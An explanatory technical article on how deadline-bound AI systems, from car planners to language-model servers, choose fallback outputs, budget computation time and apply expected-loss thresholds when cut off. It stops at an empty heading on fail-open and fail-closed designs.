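# Safe anytime behaviour for AI systems working under hard deadlines

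## Background: deadlines, interruption and fallbacks

An AI system has safe anytime behaviour if it returns an acceptable output whenever its computation stops, even if it has not finished. This matters for systems with deadlines, such as software that drives a car, prioritises patients in an emergency department or responds to a network outage. Most of the theory comes from real-time systems engineering, which deals with computers that must respond by a set time, and from AI research on anytime algorithms, which are procedures whose answers improve the longer they run. Research on anytime algorithms dates from the late 1980s.

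Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, described an imaginary control system in an intensive-care unit. The patient's respiratory symptoms are changing fast, and the system must decide whether to give a costly treatment for a condition C. The right choice depends on P(C | E), the probability that the patient has the condition given the observed symptoms E. The first estimate is rough, and further computation refines it. Computing an exact value may take too long, because the kind of exact probability calculations that medicine often needs are NP-hard, and no known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case.

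Suppose the patient's oxygen level drops and the computation stops halfway. The patient may or may not have the condition, and the system may or may not give the treatment, so there are four possible outcomes. Returning nothing has the same effect as deciding not to treat, which is right if the patient doesn't have the condition but may kill them if they do. It also discards the rough estimate the system had already computed.

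The model in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) also includes doing nothing among a robot's possible reactions to each event. This "null reaction" has a utility of zero. The zero is only a baseline, assigned to whatever happens when the robot does nothing, whether a parcel goes unsorted or someone dies.

### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Engineers classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. Failing to produce an output by a hard deadline counts as a system failure. *Scheduling Data-Intensive Workloads in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2025) gives the example of a healthcare monitor whose late analysis of patient data may lead to deaths, and adds that the damage grows with the delay. With a firm deadline, a late output is worthless but does no great harm, so, for example, a video player drops a frame that arrives after its turn. With a soft deadline,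 a late output keeps some value, which declines with time, as when a program is slow to respond to a click.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a fixed deadline at time t_d as a property of the utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, rather than of the environment. An action gives the same utility at any time up to t_d and has no effect on utility after that. A system therefore gains nothing by finishing early, and a perfect answer that arrives late is worth the same as no answer. The definition excludes soft deadlines, where a late answer still has some value.

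The traditional way to meet hard deadlines is to plan for the slowest case. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) describes how each task has a worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to run, and the designer looks for a schedule in which every task still finishes before its deadline. However, *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) points out that a strict definition of hard real time would exclude every real system, since someone could always break the hardware with a hammer. Overloads, slow memory access and bugs also cause delays, and *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) notes that controllers on cheap processors commonly miss deadlines in practice. The paper uses "weakly-hard" constraints, one form of which allows at most m missed deadlines in any k consecutive runs. For example, a controller might tolerate one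 miss in any ten runs but not three in a row.

Even when a missed deadline is tolerable, it leaves the system without an output. The fallback is the preset or precomputed output that the system uses when no valid answer arrives in time.

### Anytime algorithms

A partly finished computation often has some value, so when a system is under time pressure, asking how good a solution it can reach in the time available is more useful than asking how long it would take to finish. Horvitz objected that computer scientists usually asked the latter and so treated incomplete solutions as worthless.

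Dean and Boddy describe a robot that must classify each object on a conveyor belt and react before the object reaches the end. A partition hides part of the belt, so the robot can't see an object until it clears the partition. Longer analysis of the image makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available varies because objects arrive at irregular intervals and the belt may speed up. Dean and Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithms" for methods suited to such problems. A scheduler can suspend and resume these algorithms with almost no overhead. It can also terminate them at any time and get some answer, and the answers improve with time in a well-behaved way.

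*Scheduling Data-Intensive Workloads in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* divides an anytime task into a mandatory part, which produces the first acceptable result, and an optional part, which refines it. If the cut-off (the moment at which something outside the computation stops it) falls within the mandatory part, there is no acceptable result to return. Even an anytime algorithm therefore needs a fallback until the mandatory part is finished.

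"Improve" can also mean several things. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, lists three measures of quality:

- Certainty: how likely the result is to be correct.
- Accuracy: how close an approximate result is to the exact one.
- Specificity: how much detail a correct result contains.

How an algorithm's answers improve with time affects safety. An algorithm that improves only in specificity is never wrong when it stops early. It might return "respiratory infection" when more time would have let it name the bacterium. An algorithm that improves in certainty may return the wrong disease, so anyone using its early answers also needs to know how certain they are.

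In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms. An interruptible algorithm can be stopped without warning and still give a usable answer. A contract algorithm also trades time for quality, but it needs to know its total running time at the start and may produce nothing useful if stopped sooner. For example, a route planner with a three-second contract might spend the first two and a half seconds building a detailed map and the last half second finding a route across it. If it were stopped after two seconds, it would have most of the map but no route.

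Contract algorithms suit a deadline that is fixed and known. The intensive-care patient's condition can collapse without warning, so that case calls for an interruptible algorithm. Contract algorithms are easier to build, and *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing, 1999) showed how best to run them in sequence to make an interruptible system.

### Performance profiles

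A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's output as a function of its running time. Zilberstein uses an example with curves of the form Q(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), which rise steeply and then flatten, and rise faster when λ is larger. The table uses this form with invented numbers. The interruptible algorithm has λ = 1 per second, and the contract algorithm has λ = 2 per second, on the assumption that knowing the available time in advance lets it work twice as fast. The fixed default needs no computation and has a quality of 0.30.

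| Cut-off after | Interruptible | Contract for 1 s | Contract for 3 s | Fixed default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 s | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 s | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 s | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 s | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

At a quarter of a second, the default gives the best result. The three-second contract algorithm gives a nearly perfect result at three seconds but a useless one at two. A designer who is sure how much time the system will have would choose a contract algorithm to match. One who is unsure would choose the interruptible algorithm, which gives up some quality but scores above zero at every time in the table.

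The best moment to stop depends on both the profile and how quickly the answer loses value with delay. In the intensive-care example, Horvitz multiplied the value of the answer by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. With a factor of e^(−0.5t), the discounted value of the interruptible algorithm is (1 − e^(−t)) · e^(−0.5t), which peaks at 0.38 after ln 3, or about 1.1 seconds. This is better than the default, which is available immediately and so keeps its full value of 0.30. If the patient deteriorates and the factor becomes e^(−2t), the peak comes after 0.4 seconds and reaches only 0.15, half the value of the default. Horvitz likewise concluded from hand-drawn curves that if the patient's blood pressure suddenly falls, the best choice may be a stored policy that would be inferior if delay didn't matter.

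Performance profiles record averages, which is a weakness for safety. On a particular input, the algorithm may do much worse than its average, and extra time may even turn a good answer into a bad one. Zilberstein's "conditional" performance profiles account for part of this variation by giving a separate curve for each level of input quality, so a blurred camera image has a different curve from a sharp one. Dean and Boddy note that longer deliberation can also reduce utility, because the observations behind the answer go out of date.

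### Neural networks and reasoning models

An ordinary neural network is not an anytime algorithm. It is a stack of layers, each of which performs a mathematical operation on the numbers from the previous layer. Only the last layer produces a usable output, such as a probability for each kind of object an image might show. If the deadline arrives after layer 40 of 50, the system has only intermediate numbers and no component trained to convert them into a prediction.

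Dean and Boddy had already described this shape of profile, which they called one-shot improvement, where quality is zero up to some time τ and constant from then on. In their model, such a procedure outputs the null reaction until τ. They expected it to do well when the available time varies little or is usually much longer than the procedure needs, and poorly when the available time varies a lot. By that standard, if a decision is due within a second, a network that classifies an image in ten milliseconds needs no redesign, but a large model that takes most of the second does need one.

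A standard network does about the same amount of computation for every input of a given size, so engineers can measure its running time and plan around it. Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, are harder to plan for. They write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and each new token requires another pass through the network. An easy question might take 200 tokens and a hard one 20,000, which at 100 tokens per second is the difference between two seconds and more than three minutes. The length of the reasoning depends on what the model writes along the way, and it is hard to predict from the wording of the question. Unless engineers cap the number of tokens, there is no useful worst-case execution time. If the reasoning is cut off partway, the text may contain no answer, or only a first guess that the remaining steps would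 have overturned.

### What a cut-off system can return

Engineers use three terms for how a system behaves when a part fails or resources run short. A fail-safe system moves to a state in which it can do no harm, usually by stopping. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function, as a ventilator must. Graceful degradation means that output quality declines gradually as resources shrink; Horvitz defined it as a continuous fall in the value of the result as the computation gets less time.

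At the cut-off itself there are six things that a system can return.

- The latest partial answer is whatever result the computation has reached. In the intensive-care example it is the current estimate of P(C | E). A video server under strain does something similar when it sends only the base layer of a frame and omits the layers that add detail.
- The best answer so far is the highest-scoring complete candidate that the computation has found. It can differ from the latest one. Simulated annealing, a search method that deliberately accepts some worse solutions on the way to better ones, may be passing through a bad candidate when the cut-off comes. Returning the best requires a way to score candidates and a place to store the winner.
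- The previous cycle's plan is available to any system that recomputes its output at regular intervals. Control engineers call this holding the last value. It works for as long as the situation resembles the one for which the system made the plan.
- A fixed default is an output that designers chose in advance. Vreman and colleagues treat setting the control signal to zero as the standard alternative to holding it. Whether zero is safe depends on the signal: zero throttle lets a car slow down, while zero steering angle in a bend sends it off the road.
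- A wider or more cautious answer claims less than a finished computation would. Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper (2013), in *Bounded Conditioning*, presented a method that computes an upper and a lower bound on a probability and narrows the gap with further computation. If the bounds at the cut-off are 0.2 and 0.7, and treatment is worthwhile at any probability above 0.15, the unfinished answer already settles the matter. If the threshold is 0.5, it does not.
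- A handover passes the decision to a person. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* imagines a medical device, the "Life-a-Tron", that alerts hospital staff when it is about to miss a deadline. The alert has to come early enough for someone to act on it.

A system can combine fallbacks, for instance by keeping a ventilator at its previous setting while calling a nurse. The choice among them depends on the consequences each would have at that moment.

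The designer must also decide what happens to the unfinished computation. Vreman and colleagues compare two strategies for controllers that run once per period. Under "Kill", the late job ends immediately and the next one starts on time with fresh measurements. Under "Skip-Next", the late job continues into the following period and no new job starts until that period is over. Skip-Next keeps the work already done, but the resulting command is based on old measurements. If a late answer is worthless, only Kill makes sense, because a job that runs past its deadline takes processor time from the next one and produces a result the system must discard.

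## Working out how much time the system has

Engineers find a deadline by working back from the harm they want to prevent. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when an obstacle comes into view 60 m ahead, and the car can brake at 7 m/s². It needs v²/2a = 400/14 = 28.6 m to stop. That leaves 31.4 m of road before braking must begin, which the car covers in 1.57 s. The brakes take 0.2 s to act and checking the command takes another 0.1 s, so 1.27 s remains for computation.

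The car hits the obstacle at 5.3 m/s if the command comes 0.1 s after this deadline, and at 11.8 m/s if it comes 0.5 s after.

The subtraction uses distances, not times. Subtracting times gives too small an answer, because a braking car averages half its initial speed and so covers half the distance it would at constant speed. At a constant 20 m/s, the car would reach the obstacle in 3 s, and it takes 2.86 s to stop, so subtracting times would leave only 0.14 s.

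The available time starts when the obstacle comes into view, so the 1.27 s has to cover taking the camera image, moving it to the processor and recognising what it shows, as well as choosing to brake. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the sensors of an Uber test car detected a pedestrian several seconds before the car hit and killed her, but the software did not recognise the danger in time.

The budget is also very sensitive to conditions. The table repeats the calculation with the obstacle still 60 m away.

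| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Time for computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 7 m/s² | 28.6 m | 1.27 s |
| 25 m/s | 7 m/s² | 44.6 m | 0.31 s |
| 20 m/s | 4 m/s² (wet road) | 50.0 m | 0.20 s |
| 30 m/s | 7 m/s² | 64.3 m | none |

Driving a quarter faster cuts the time budget by three quarters. Above about 27 m/s no time is left, so no computer would be fast enough. A car that can detect obstacles only 60 m ahead therefore has to slow down before one appears. Slowing down is often a cheaper way to gain time than installing a faster processor.

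### The fault-tolerant time interval

Car makers use a similar quantity for faults in components. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time between a fault and a hazardous event it could cause. The vehicle has to detect the fault and react to it within that interval. Texas Instruments' safety guidance for one of its microcontrollers uses the interval to work out how often the chip should test itself. If the interval is 100 ms and reaching a safe state takes 40 ms, testing every 80 ms is too infrequent, because a fault just after one test could go undetected for nearly 80 ms, leaving only about 20 ms to reach a safe state.

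The standard requires manufacturers to identify the interval and divide it up, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that it gives very little guidance on how. The start of the interval is fairly easy to fix, since engineers can record when a fault occurs, but the end is harder. In the braking example, the hazardous event could be the collision, 3 s after the obstacle appears, or the moment when a collision becomes unavoidable, after 1.57 s. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) say in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* that this is currently a matter of judgement. They propose scoring the danger from 0 to 100, using inputs such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers then introduce a fault, time how long the score takes to cross a threshold, and use the shortest time they find for each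 hazard. That time will be too long if they don't test the situation in which the danger develops fastest.

Jones, Awowede and colleagues (2021) present a simpler method for trucks in *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*. Engineers first agree on how far a malfunction may move the truck, then calculate how long it takes to move that far. For instance, if a fault makes a stationary truck accelerate at 2 m/s² and the acceptable distance is 1 m, the interval is √(2 × 1/2) = 1 s. If the acceptable distance is 25 cm, the interval is half a second. People can still disagree about the acceptable distance, but they can picture it.

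The interval may not apply to an AI system that runs late without malfunctioning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when nothing has malfunctioned. A planner that runs late because the street is crowded may contain no fault. One remedy is to write the deadline into the planner's requirements, so that a late output counts as a malfunction.

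### Dividing up the control cycle

Many systems decide repeatedly, in cycles of fixed length, and each cycle has to hold more than the decision. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, state the rule for AI that manages telecommunication networks:

T_decision + T_assurance + T_enforcement ≤ T_control

The model's time is what remains of the cycle after setting aside time for assurance (checking that the decision is acceptable) and enforcement (putting it into effect). In O-RAN, an open design for mobile networks, the faster of two controllers works in cycles of between 10 ms and 1 s. If a cycle lasts 100 ms, assurance takes 15 ms and enforcement takes 20 ms, the model has 65 ms. If a team gives it the full 100 ms, every slow decision will go out late or unchecked.

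Checking for conflicts between controllers can itself take too long. Comparing every pair of N controllers takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten controllers but 4,950 for a hundred. Belter and Głąbowski suggest comparing only controllers that share resources, making the essential checks inside the cycle, and running deeper analysis in the background for use in later cycles. If the system still can't resolve a conflict in time, it rejects the lower-priority action and lets the other proceed. This is a proposed design whose real timings have not yet been measured.

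Some checking time has to come at the end of the cycle, just before the action, because the results of earlier checks go out of date. Belter and Głąbowski give the example of an energy-saving controller that decides to switch off a radio carrier while traffic is low. The decision passes its check, but then another controller forecasts a surge in demand. The original decision is now wrong, although neither controller has made a mistake.

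### Worst-case execution time

To use the rule, engineers need an upper limit for each term. They can find a program's worst-case execution time by analysis, which traces every path through the program on a model of the processor, or by measurement, which runs the program many times and takes the longest time, usually adding a margin. Analysis gives a true upper limit if the hardware model is right. But most large neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), and GPU makers publish little about how their chips schedule work internally. This makes analysis difficult, so engineers mostly use measurement.

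*Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) measures how long a language model takes to advise a driver, for example as the car approaches a stop sign. It ran each of three Llama 3 models 300 times and set each model's deadline to its longest measured time: 186 ms for the model with 1 billion parameters, 250 ms for 8 billion and 613 ms for 70 billion. But later runs can exceed these times. If they behave like the earlier ones, about one in 301 will, which at one run per second means a late answer about every five minutes.

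These deadlines also come from the machine. A designer needs to work them out separately from the limit set by the road, such as the 1.27 s, and then check whether they fit within it. At 20 m/s a car travels 12.3 m in 613 ms, and whether that is acceptable depends on the distance to the stop sign.

A network of fixed size can take nearly the same time on every run if the hardware is well controlled. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) tested models that must respond every millisecond. With real-time priority, the slowest cycle on an A100 GPU took only 45.2 microseconds longer than the median, and two methods that ran on an ordinary processor did better still. Sharing a GPU makes timing less regular, because an urgent kernel (a unit of GPU work) can't interrupt one that is already running. A small model with a one-millisecond deadline may have to wait for a large model's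 kernel to finish. A model can also run more slowly under light load, because the processor core slows down between runs. One model took 88.8 microseconds when it ran 1,000 times a second but 228 when it ran 400 times a second. Timing a model in a tight loop on an otherwise idle machine misses both effects.

A language model's running time also depends on the length of its answer, unlike that of an image-recognition network, as *Fast Distributed Inference Serving for Large Language Models* (2023) points out. *TimeBill* (2025) adds that the length also varies between models given the same prompt, so a predictor has to match the particular model in use. The total time for a request, in the notation of *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), is

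T_end = TTFT(L_p) + Σ TBT_i, for i from 1 to L_o − 1

TTFT, the time to the first token, depends on the prompt length L_p. Each TBT is the time between one token and the next, and L_o is the number of output tokens. A cap on L_o limits the number of gaps between tokens, but engineers must also limit the length of each gap. If the first token takes at most 200 ms and each gap at most 20 ms, a budget of 1.27 s allows 54 tokens. If other users' requests double the gaps to 40 ms, the same budget allows 27.

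### Timing guarantees for language-model servers

A model's response time on a shared server depends on the other requests, and late answers become more common as the load rises. While a model writes, the server stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a part of GPU memory called the KV cache. *Efficient LLM Serving on Hybrid Real-time and Best-effort Requests* (2025) explains that an urgent request can still fail to run, even with priority, because less urgent ones have filled this memory, and clearing it delays them. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) shows that if the expected workload exceeds the cache's capacity, delays grow without bound under any scheduling algorithm. To guarantee deadlines, a server must therefore be able to reject requests.

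Response-time analysis is the classical way to decide which work a system can accept. For a task with fixed priority, the worst-case response time R satisfies

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R/T_j⌉ C_j

where C is the task's own execution time, B is the longest it can wait for lower-priority work already running, and the sum covers higher-priority tasks, each of which takes C_j and recurs every T_j. The brackets round up. R is on both sides because a longer wait gives more urgent work time to arrive. Suppose C is 30 ms, B is 10 ms, and one higher-priority task takes 20 ms every 50 ms. Starting from 40 ms, the formula gives 60, then 80, then 80 again, so the task always finishes within 80 ms.

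In 2026 Amine Marref, Khaled Tarmissi and Hassene Chaibi applied response-time theory to language models. Their system, Chronos, has an admission test that covers deadlines for both the first token and the gaps between later ones. The test assumes the longest permitted output and uses a formula to calculate how long each step takes. Tsai (2026), in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, describes the test as sound for a server with one GPU and reports that Chronos missed no deadlines in simulation, even at tenfold load. However, the test is conservative. When Tsai adapted it to a server handling several requests at once, the safe setting admitted no requests with deadlines of 1.2 s or less, though Chronos itself might do better than this adaptation.

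Tsai takes a different approach, for servers where a learned component decides which requests to accept. A small guard reserves places for up to B "assured" requests in each one-second window and runs them first, whatever the learned component proposes. If the server handles C requests at once and none takes longer than s_max, an assured request finishes within

s_max × (1 + ⌈B/C⌉)

The request may first wait for a running job to end, which takes up to s_max. The server then works through the assured requests in groups of C. With four places, four reserved requests per second and an s_max of 660 ms, the bound is 1.32 s. This bound holds only if the server has enough capacity and assured requests don't pile up from one window to the next.

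Tsai tested the guard on two V100 GPUs with a 35-billion-parameter model that wrote about 16 tokens per answer. In 40 runs with a badly calibrated learned component, all 2,880 assured requests met a deadline of 1.82 s. Without the guard, 86–94% missed it. However, the formula gives 1.98 s for the six places per second reserved in these runs, so it did not guarantee this result. The 660 ms ceiling is also not a proven worst case, although the slowest assured request in those runs took 601 ms. When Tsai reserved more work than the server could do, 69% of assured requests were late.

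Longer answers need much longer deadlines. Tsai found that serving a full batch took about 183 ms plus 14.9 ms per output token. At 256 tokens that is 4 s, so a deadline would have to be at least 8 s. For the car in the example, even the 16-token version would miss the 1.27 s budget in the worst case.

In tests with bursts of real traffic, the guard rejected a third of the assured requests and served the rest on time. A rejected request needs a fallback, as a late one does, but the caller receives the rejection at the start, when it still has most of its time left to do something else.

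Tsai also shows why a system needs a lower limit on running time as well as an upper one. If even the shortest possible run would end after the deadline, the system can abandon the request without losing anything. If the longest possible run would end before it, the system can count on an answer. Take 236 ms and 660 ms as the two limits. With 200 ms left there is no point in starting, and with 700 ms left the answer will arrive. With 400 ms left it is worth starting, but the fallback should be ready. (The 236 ms is the median of 12 measurements, and Tsai saw runs as short as 234 ms, so this limit is an assumption too.)

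### Mandatory and optional parts

If the worst case is far longer than the typical case, reserving enough time for it leaves most of the machine's capacity unused. In 1991, Jane Liu and colleagues described an alternative called imprecise computation, which divides each task into a mandatory part and an optional part. The optional part can stop at any point, so engineers only have to guarantee time for the mandatory part. The scheduler divides the remaining time among the optional parts to keep the total error small. A task's error depends on how much of its optional part is left unfinished.

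Suppose a car has 100 ms per cycle for two jobs. Detecting pedestrians has a mandatory part of 30 ms and an optional part of 30 ms, and reading road signs has a mandatory part of 20 ms and an optional part of 40 ms. Running everything would take 120 ms, so the design would fail a conventional analysis. The mandatory parts take 50 ms, which leaves 50 ms for optional work. If each missing millisecond of pedestrian detection matters twice as much as one of sign reading, the scheduler gives detection all 30 ms of its optional time and sign reading the remaining 20 ms. If the mandatory parts run 15 ms over in one cycle, the scheduler takes all 15 ms from sign reading's optional time.

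Some optional work is useless unless it finishes. Liu and colleagues treat this as a separate case, where the scheduler must run each optional part completely or skip it. In the example, the optional sign reading needs 40 ms and only 20 ms is left over, so that time goes unused. They also describe ways to build tasks that split well. A program can save intermediate results, skip steps that only refine the answer, or keep a fast, rough version alongside the full one.

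A language model can work this way if it writes its decision first and its explanation afterwards. On Tsai's server, the mandatory part might be a 16-token decision with a ceiling of 660 ms, and the optional part the other 240 tokens. Someone still has to bound the worst-case execution time, but only for the mandatory part.

### Limits on missed deadlines

A weakly hard constraint, written (m,K), allows at most m misses in any K consecutive cycles. Some authors instead use m for the number of deadlines the task must meet. An average miss rate is a poor substitute because it leaves out the order of the misses. Both sequences below miss four cycles in twenty.

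| Pattern | Cycles (✓ met, ✗ missed) | Miss rate | Longest run of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | ✓✓✓✓✗ ✓✓✓✓✗ ✓✓✓✓✗ ✓✓✓✓✗ | 20% | 1 |
| Bunched | ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓✓✗✗ ✗✗✓✓✓ ✓✓✓✓✓ | 20% | 4 |

The car travelling at 25 m/s has 0.31 s for computation. If it takes a new image and starts again every 0.1 s, the worst case is an obstacle that appears just after an image is taken. The car then waits 0.1 s for the next image, loses 0.1 s for each missed cycle, and needs another 0.1 s for the cycle that succeeds. If no two misses are consecutive, this takes at most 0.3 s and the car stops in time. With four misses in a row, it can take 0.6 s, and the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

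The choice of K matters as much as the ratio. The constraint (1,5), which allows one miss in any five cycles, rules out the bunched sequence, but (4,20) permits it at the same 20% rate. Under (1,2) the task can miss every other cycle, a rate of 50%, and the car still stops in time because the task never misses two cycles in a row. An engineer can derive this car's limit on consecutive misses directly from the braking calculation, before choosing any model or processor.

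Missed deadlines also tend to cluster, because whatever delayed one cycle, such as a busy server, is often still there in the next. If 1% of cycles miss their deadlines independently, a system running ten cycles a second will miss two in a row about once every 17 minutes. If half of all misses are followed by another, this will happen about every 20 seconds, even though the average miss rate is still 1%.

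## Deciding what to return at the cut-off

When time runs out, the system should return the output with the lowest expected loss, given what it has computed so far. An output's expected loss is the average loss it would cause across the possible situations, weighted by their probability. The output with the lowest expected loss may not be the most probable answer. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

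Suppose a monitor watches for gas leaks in a factory and can either sound an alarm or stay silent. A missed leak has a loss of 20 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If p is the probability of a leak, silence has an expected loss of 20p and an alarm has an expected loss of 1 − p. These are equal at p = 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the monitor should sound the alarm whenever p is above that. If the computation stops when p is 10%, the monitor should sound the alarm even though "no leak" is the most likely answer, because the alarm has an expected loss of 0.9 and silence has an expected loss of 2.

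For any two outputs of this kind, the threshold is

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so 10 and 200 give the same threshold as 1 and 20. Medicine has used an equivalent rule since 1980. As Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, describe it, a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes Harm/(Harm + Benefit).

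Elkan warns that people often measure costs from different baselines without noticing. For instance, a designer might assign a cost of 1 to a false alarm because it interrupts work, and also a benefit of 1 to correct silence because work continues. This counts the same interruption twice, so a false alarm effectively costs 2 and the threshold rises to 2/22, or 9.1%.

The rule also works with more than two outputs. Suppose the monitor can also alert an operator to check the pipe. The check always adds a loss of 0.2 for staff time, and if there is a leak, the delay adds another 4.

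| Probability of a leak | Silence | Check | Alarm | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.99 | Silence |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Check |
| 30% | 6.00 | 1.40 | 0.70 | Alarm |

The check is now the best output between 1.25% and 16%. The comparison should therefore cover every output the system could return at the cut-off, including its fallback.

### When the probabilities are wrong

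The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. If the monitor reports a 3% chance of a leak when the actual chance is 10%, it fails to raise the alarm when it should.

Confidence estimates from unfinished computations are often badly calibrated. Some neural networks have early exits, which are extra output heads that give a prediction before the later layers run. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) examined the exits of BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, on a task with two possible answers. At the fourth layer, the model gave the wrong answer a probability above 70% for about 12% of the samples, so a system cut off there would return those wrong answers with high confidence.

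One remedy is to measure calibration separately at each exit. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) does this with a reliability diagram, which maps a network's reported confidence to its actual accuracy at that confidence. If leaks are present in 10% of the cases where the monitor reports a 3% chance of one, the system can replace 3% with 10% before it applies the rule.

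This correction works only if the model ranks cases by danger in roughly the right order. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found that a model's ranking can be unreliable too. They had five language models research hard questions on the web and report their confidence at every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs ended in a correct answer. When one successful and one failed run were compared at random, the successful run had the higher halfway confidence at most 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Using confidence at the end of the run, the figure was 85%.

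Correcting the average from 77% to 31% would barely help to tell good runs from bad ones, so the system would have to treat almost all half-finished runs alike. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agents switching from one line of search to another, which makes their earlier confidence irrelevant. On programming tasks, where early actions change files and so constrain later ones, the halfway figure was between 66% and 78% for the three models tested.

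More computation does not always improve calibration, either. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration improved as models wrote out more of their reasoning. But *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found the reverse for Gemini 2.5 Flash on statements from climate reports. The model's overconfidence rose from 6 percentage points with no reasoning to 21 with 384 tokens of it. Designers can't assume that an early answer will be overconfident, or that it will be underconfident, so they need to measure calibration at the cut-off times their system will face.

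Designers who can't get a reliable probability may still have a range. Suppose they know only that the probability of a leak is between 2% and 30%. Silence could have an expected loss as high as 6, while the alarm's can't exceed 0.98. A cautious designer would choose the alarm, although silence would be better at the bottom of the range.

### Who should apply the rule

A language model may have a good estimate of the probability and still choose the wrong action. Liu and colleagues gave four models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. The prompts included numbers for how bad a miss and a false alarm would be, with ratios of up to 20 to 1 in each direction. The models' internal activations held about as much information on each patient's risk as conventional statistical classifiers extract. A larger number for misses should push the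 answer towards "high", and a larger number for false alarms towards "low". Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed both this test and a check that the answers shifted steadily as the ratio changed. Usually, a larger number moved the answer in the same direction whichever error it described.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on decisions in which the probability determines the correct action. The models acted against the probabilities they had just stated, and they changed those probabilities when the prompt mentioned payoffs. Fine-tuning on the threshold rule made them substantially more consistent, including on subjects and wordings not in the training data.

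The evidence on larger models is mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often stated their uncertainty accurately but ignored it when choosing, even under severe penalties. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' choices fit their estimates of success, but the estimates were too high. After failing half of their previous tasks, the models still predicted they would succeed more often than not.

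In both cases it is safer to make the choice outside the model. The model outputs a probability, the system corrects it using measured calibration, and a few lines of ordinary code compare the result with the threshold. Elkan recommended the same division of work in 2001, for simpler classifiers. The code also takes almost no time to run, which matters at a deadline.

Someone has to set the loss values in advance. Yamin and colleagues also trained models to identify any missing value and decline to decide. That is sensible when a person can supply the value, but at a hard deadline declining to decide is also an output with its own expected loss.

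### Disputed and changing losses

People disagree about how bad each kind of error is. A safety officer might say that a missed leak is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and a production manager might say 10 times. The safety officer would then sound the alarm when the probability of a leak is above 2.0%, and the manager when it is above 9.1%. They disagree only about cases between those two figures, so at 10% both would sound the alarm. Working out the thresholds first helps show how often the dispute would change the output, which may be rare.

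They could instead agree on a limit for the false omission rate, which is the share of cases the system clears that are in fact dangerous. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses this measure for systems that screen text for harmful content, with blocking as the fallback when the screening model is uncertain. Because the rate is an average, it can hide high-risk cases. If the monitor clears 95 cases with a 0.1% chance of a leak and 5 cases with a 10% chance, the rate is only 0.6%, but those 5 cases should have set off the alarm. A threshold on each case avoids this problem.

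The right threshold can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card-payment example, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance and refusing a fraudulent one gains $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On these figures the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least 3.8%, so a single threshold would be wrong for most payments.

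The harm a fallback does also depends on how many systems use it at once. Suppose 40 leak monitors share a server. When it slows down, they all time out together and sound 40 alarms. With four operators and two minutes per alarm, the last check starts 18 minutes after the first. If this congestion raises the harm of a false alarm from 1 to 5, and the harm of a miss stays at 20, the leak probability that justifies an alarm rises from 4.8% to 20%. Alarms for probabilities between those two thresholds would then do more harm than good, and it would be better to send the operators to the most likely leaks first.

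Cut-offs cluster when a system is overloaded, so designers should estimate the burden a fallback creates under overload. An estimate made under light load, with one monitor failing at a time, will be too low.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

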